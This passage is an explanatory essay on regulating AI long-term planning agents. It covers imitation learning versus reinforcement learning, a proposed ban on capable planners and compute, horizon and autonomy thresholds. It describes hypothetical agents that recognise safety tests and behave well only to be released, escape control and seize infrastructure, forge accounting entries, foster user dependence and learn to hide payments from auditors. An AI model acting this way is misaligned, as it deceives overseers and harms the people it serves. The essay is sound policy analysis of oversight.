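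Wyeth rejected both options. People learn, so a faithful imitator of people must learn as they do, and he expects better algorithms to imitate them faithfully for longer. He thinks the obstacles are much the same as those to continual learning in language models generally, which somebody will have to overcome anyway. He granted that someone might first find a different solution, which might not carry over to pure imitation.

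Byrnes proposed a test with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns chess by playing itself. Developers would stop its training at a rating of 2,500, which is grandmaster level, and train an imitator on the whole history of its improvement. The imitator would then have to improve to 3,500 with no further weight changes or self-play. A player with that lead would take about 99.7 per cent of the points. Wyeth first said that this was certainly impossible. When Byrnes explained that he was including future imitation methods, Wyeth said that it would work, though the imitator might need a chess simulator and about as many games as AlphaZero plays. Allowing those games would remove one of the test's main conditions.

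Gwern Branwen had suggested that a language model could write out positions and estimates of their value as text, look a few moves ahead, and then train itself to predict the improved estimates. Byrnes didn't dispute that this might work. But the weights would change to make the estimates more accurate, whether or not a person would make the same estimates, so the proposal doesn't help an argument that relies on the model imitating people.

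Wyeth and Byrnes came closer to agreement after the March post. Wyeth explained that his imitator could change its weights as it worked, as long as training had selected the method for changing them based on how well the results matched a person. Byrnes restated this as a search through a family of learning algorithms for the one that behaves like Joe, and agreed that it could work in principle. The difficulty is finding a family broad enough to include that algorithm but small enough to search. Byrnes notes that even ambitious searches over learning algorithms have covered only about 100 bits of choices, far less information than the source code of a real learning algorithm contains.

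Byrnes asked why, if such a search succeeded, people shouldn't just run a million copies of Joe at 100 times human speed and have them solve the remaining safety problems. Wyeth replied that it may be hard to imitate a person faithfully for 1,000 years, the time each copy would live through in a decade. Nobody has lived that long, so it isn't clear what a correct imitation would do.

Wyeth's position is consistent, but it answers the objection that learning and imitation must conflict only by assuming a method that doesn't exist. Today, a developer who wants the protection of imitation has to accept an agent that stops learning when its training ends.

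### Doing the same work with less RL

Avoiding RL also has a drawback for a company content with a frozen agent. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argues that a developer who gives up RL may need a much smarter model to get the same amount of useful work. Something has to select useful behaviour from everything the model might do. On Byrnes's invented figures for a hard proof, a model with only pre-training would need about 357 attempts to reach the 30% chance of success that RL gives it on a single attempt, and somebody would still have to recognize the correct proof. The alternative to making so many attempts is to use a better predictor.

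Greenblatt regards that as a bad trade in many cases, because he thinks much of the danger grows with how smart the model is. He would rather cut RL that teaches a model to pursue clever strategies that people don't understand or wouldn't have thought of, and RL on results that the model can fake and does fake in a noticeable fraction of attempts. He is much less worried about RL in which a person reads the whole run and rates how good it looks, although a model can learn to flatter the rater.

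He also suspects that developers use too little of some safer kinds of RL. High-quality feedback on how a model does a task, rather than on its results, could make the model useful before it became much smarter, but it takes a lot of skilled human labour. If he is right, a rule that discouraged all RL equally could push developers towards larger models and away from this kind of training. Greenblatt's list is also limited, because he thinks that AI with abilities far beyond people's would eventually require training in strategies that people can't follow.

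One developer's restraint may not last either. The person who opened that discussion pointed out that if someone found a way to reach a given level of ability without RL, another developer could add RL and go further.

### A ban on capable long-term planners

A law could bind every developer. In their *Science* article, Cohen and colleagues propose that governments forbid developers from building sufficiently capable LTPAs and tightly control the resources needed to build them. Their proposal combines mandatory reporting with production controls to prevent unlawful development.

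The ban covers only long-term planning agents that are also "dangerously capable". As Osogami quotes the article, a system meets that condition if its developers trained it with enough resources that it might have dangerous capabilities. A developer therefore couldn't escape the ban by pointing out that the finished system hadn't shown any.

In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen described how an authority might apply this. The authority would list the capabilities an agent would need to escape human control and take over infrastructure, then estimate what resources and kind of training would produce them. One rough measure is the number of arithmetic operations, or floating-point operations (FLOPs), used in training. Cohen suggested a threshold of 10 to the power of twenty-something, or perhaps thirty-something, depending on the next few years. The ban would not cover systems below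 the threshold or "pure human imitations" of any size. Cohen and Hutter likewise want imitators spared heavy restrictions.

Cohen admits that the rule would stop some harmless systems. He thinks research could narrow it, and that governments should relax it once someone knows how to build a capable planner that would decline an opportunity to take control, but he doesn't think they can wait for that research before adopting the rule. A government could reach developers abroad by restricting their access to the necessary resources or by negotiating treaties with verification. If a ban proved politically impossible for now, he would support export controls on hardware and more openness about companies' safety tests.

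### Why testing can't clear a planner

Cohen and colleagues prefer a ban to a licence that depends on tests because testing whether an agent would escape human control is either dangerous or unreliable. The most direct test is to give the agent a real chance to escape, but the agent might succeed. The alternative is a fake chance, which works only if the agent doesn't recognize it. An agent that does recognize it has a strong incentive to behave well, since it must pass the test to be released.

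Suppose an agent recognizes 99 tests in 100 and misbehaves in the rest. A thousand tests would expose it about ten times. A slightly more perceptive agent that recognizes every test would pass them all, however many were run. Cohen therefore expects that years of successful research on less capable agents could provide no evidence about the first agent to recognize every test. Under this argument, testing is still worthwhile because failures are informative, but a clean record cannot justify release.

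The same reasoning is a problem for Cohen's exemption. A hidden planner that imitated people throughout training would pass the tests too. If tests can't show that an LTPA is safe, they can't show that an imitator that might contain one is safe. The exemption therefore has to rest entirely on the theoretical arguments that such a planner is unlikely, and Cohen and Hutter don't call their own argument for this conclusive.

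### Four systems under the ban

A base model is the easiest case, because its developers trained it only to predict text. But Cohen's exemption is for imitations of people, and recent training text also contains the output of other models and records of AI agents at work. An authority would have to decide how much of this text a model can be trained on and still count as a "pure" imitation. It would also have to examine any scaffold around the model, because one that searches for the plan with the best year-end result turns an exempt model into a planner without further training.

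A chat model with light preference training is technically an RL agent, but the ban wouldn't cover it because people reward it for single replies, which makes its horizon one reply long. That horizon could lengthen without any visible change in the product. If the developer began rewarding replies based on whether users were still subscribed a month later, the model would have a month-long horizon and an incentive to make users dependent on it.

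An agent trained by RL on day-long tasks is close to what Cohen and colleagues have in mind, but the definition doesn't specify whether a day counts as long. An office agent could forge an entry in the morning and benefit when the accounts balance that night, but a day is too short for it to gain anything by securing its position for next year. A law would need to set a numerical threshold, and any threshold would encourage developers to train on tasks just below it.

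The hardest case is a model distilled from that agent. Its own training uses no reward, so a developer could describe it as an imitator, but it can forge entries as often as its teacher and may have learned to plan in the same way. It doesn't qualify for Cohen's exemption, because the agent it imitates isn't human, yet it may not clearly meet the definition of an LTPA. The sensible default would be to classify a distilled model by its teacher unless the developer can show that the dangerous behaviour didn't carry over. The authority would need records of where the training data came from to do this, because nobody can reliably recover that information from the finished model.

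### How policy has taken up the distinction

The Centre for Future Generations' *Policy Recommendations for the South Korea AI Safety Summit* asked governments to prohibit LTPAs until developers know how to make them transparent and fully controllable. Its definition differs from the one in *Science* and covers systems that carry out complex, multi-step strategies based on human-assigned rewards and on internal goals that the system generates and its creators can't see. It doesn't mention a long horizon, so an agent that repairs software in an hour might qualify. The centre also says that current tests can't clearly detect such goals. If so, an authority couldn't tell which systems the prohibition covers.

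Existing law has relied on a simpler measure, the total compute used in training. As Osogami explains, the EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOPs, and the developer then has duties such as providing technical documentation. This threshold doesn't distinguish between training a model to predict human text and training it to maximize a reward. A US executive order from October 2023 was also based on compute, but President Trump repealed it. Cohen said in 2024 that California's SB 1047, a bill on harms such as mass casualties or half a billion dollars of damage, wasn't really about loss of control at all.

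### Computation, horizon or autonomy

An authority could also draw the line somewhere other than between imitators and planners. The table applies three simple rules to the same four systems, assuming that the first three are large models, the agent takes thousands of actions a day, and the distilled model has 7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens. The limits of one hour and 1,000 actions are illustrative.

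| A rule that covers systems with | Base model | Chat model | Agent trained on day-long tasks | Small distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| over 10²⁵ FLOPs of training | Covered | Covered | Covered | Not covered |
| reward for consequences over an hour away | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered only if its teacher's training counts |
| over 1,000 actions in a row without a person | Covered only in a scaffold | Rarely covered | Covered | Covered if it does the same work |

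Training compute is easy to estimate with a common rule of thumb, 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. For Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, this gives nearly 4 × 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The distilled model took about 4 × 10²², roughly 1/240 of the EU threshold, though it may have acquired much of a dangerous teacher's skill. The estimate also excludes computation at the time of use. Osogami warns that including it would be hard, because agents can store results and reuse them later, which makes it unclear where one run ends and the next begins.

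A rule on the rewarded horizon best matches Cohen's reason for concern. It would allow methods such as MONA (myopic optimization with non-myopic approval), which Farquhar and co-authors proposed in 2025. MONA rewards each action for its immediate result and for how useful an overseer expects it to be later. What actually happens later doesn't affect the reward. The overseer can think months ahead, but the agent gains nothing from a scheme unless the overseer approves of the individual steps.

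To close the obvious loopholes, the rule could define a system's horizon as the longest delay between an action and any signal the developer uses to make that action more or less likely. A company that keeps only the runs with the most cash at year end would then have a one-year horizon, even if it never used RL. The rule would still miss a scaffold that searches for a distant result, because the search involves no training. It could also be too strict with narrow systems. According to one proposal for an international pause, an AI that only predicts bond prices ten years ahead may be less risky than one that maximizes a company's profits this quarter, so the range of things a system can affect should count too.

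Osogami is concerned about long sequences of individually harmless actions, so he would regulate agents by how long they act without a person, however their developers built them. In the simplest version, if experience shows that every sequence of up to T − 1 actions has very low risk, an agent may take T actions. An authority can apply this rule without observing the state of the world, which would be impossible for an agent acting freely on the internet. However, the risk must be low enough to allow for the extra action. If each extra action adds at most 1 in 100,000 to the risk, 10,000 of them could add up to 10 percentage points, so permission for longer runs would need new evidence along the way.

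This is the only one of the three rules that directly addresses scaffolds. It would also restrict a faithful imitator that pays bills for months. That restriction is reasonable given the risk from repetition, but it ignores any safety that imitation provides. A company could evade the rule by having 100 agents take 1,000 actions each and pass their notes along, or by employing someone to press "continue" every 1,000 actions without reading anything. A short sequence of actions can also do serious harm if Osogami is wrong that people can recognize every dangerous action in advance.

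### Measured behaviour and learning after release

A regulator could ignore how a system was trained and set rules for what it does or what goes on inside it. Josh Joseph and Seán Boddy propose measuring the agency of language-model agents from their internal representations, according to the Berkman Klein Center (2025). Regulators could then set limits according to risk, with hard ceilings for the most dangerous levels, and insurers could base premiums on the same measurements. In principle, this approach would treat the RL agent and its distilled copy alike if they had the same tendencies. It would miss any tendency the measurement didn't detect, and developers might train models, deliberately or not, to score low without becoming less agentic.

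Continual learning would add another weakness to behavioural tests, besides the one Cohen describes. The Centre for Future Generations' *Why we should regulate AI before deployment* points out that current evaluations assume training has ended before release. A system that keeps adapting may change so much that the original results no longer apply. An office agent that updated itself every night would have updated 14 times by the end of a two-week evaluation.

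*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* explains that the changes might be for the worse because developers can choose training tasks carefully, but after release an agent learns from whatever job it has. People whose employers reward billable hours may become less honest about their time, and an agent could learn the same lesson. Evaluators would also struggle to imitate months of real memories in a test. According to the post, the danger is much smaller if the agent stores what it learns as readable text and can't drift far from the version that developers tested. It suggests that developers could also repeat some character training every day and examine the agent at intervals, though the examinations would be expensive.

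Rules based on training would need the same repeated checks. For example, the office imitator might qualify in January as a pure imitation of the clerk, and the company might then retrain it each night on payments that no supplier or auditor had challenged within 90 days. By summer the agent would be learning from consequences three months away, even though no engineer had written a reward function. It could learn to keep payments from being noticed, since that is a reliable way to avoid challenges.
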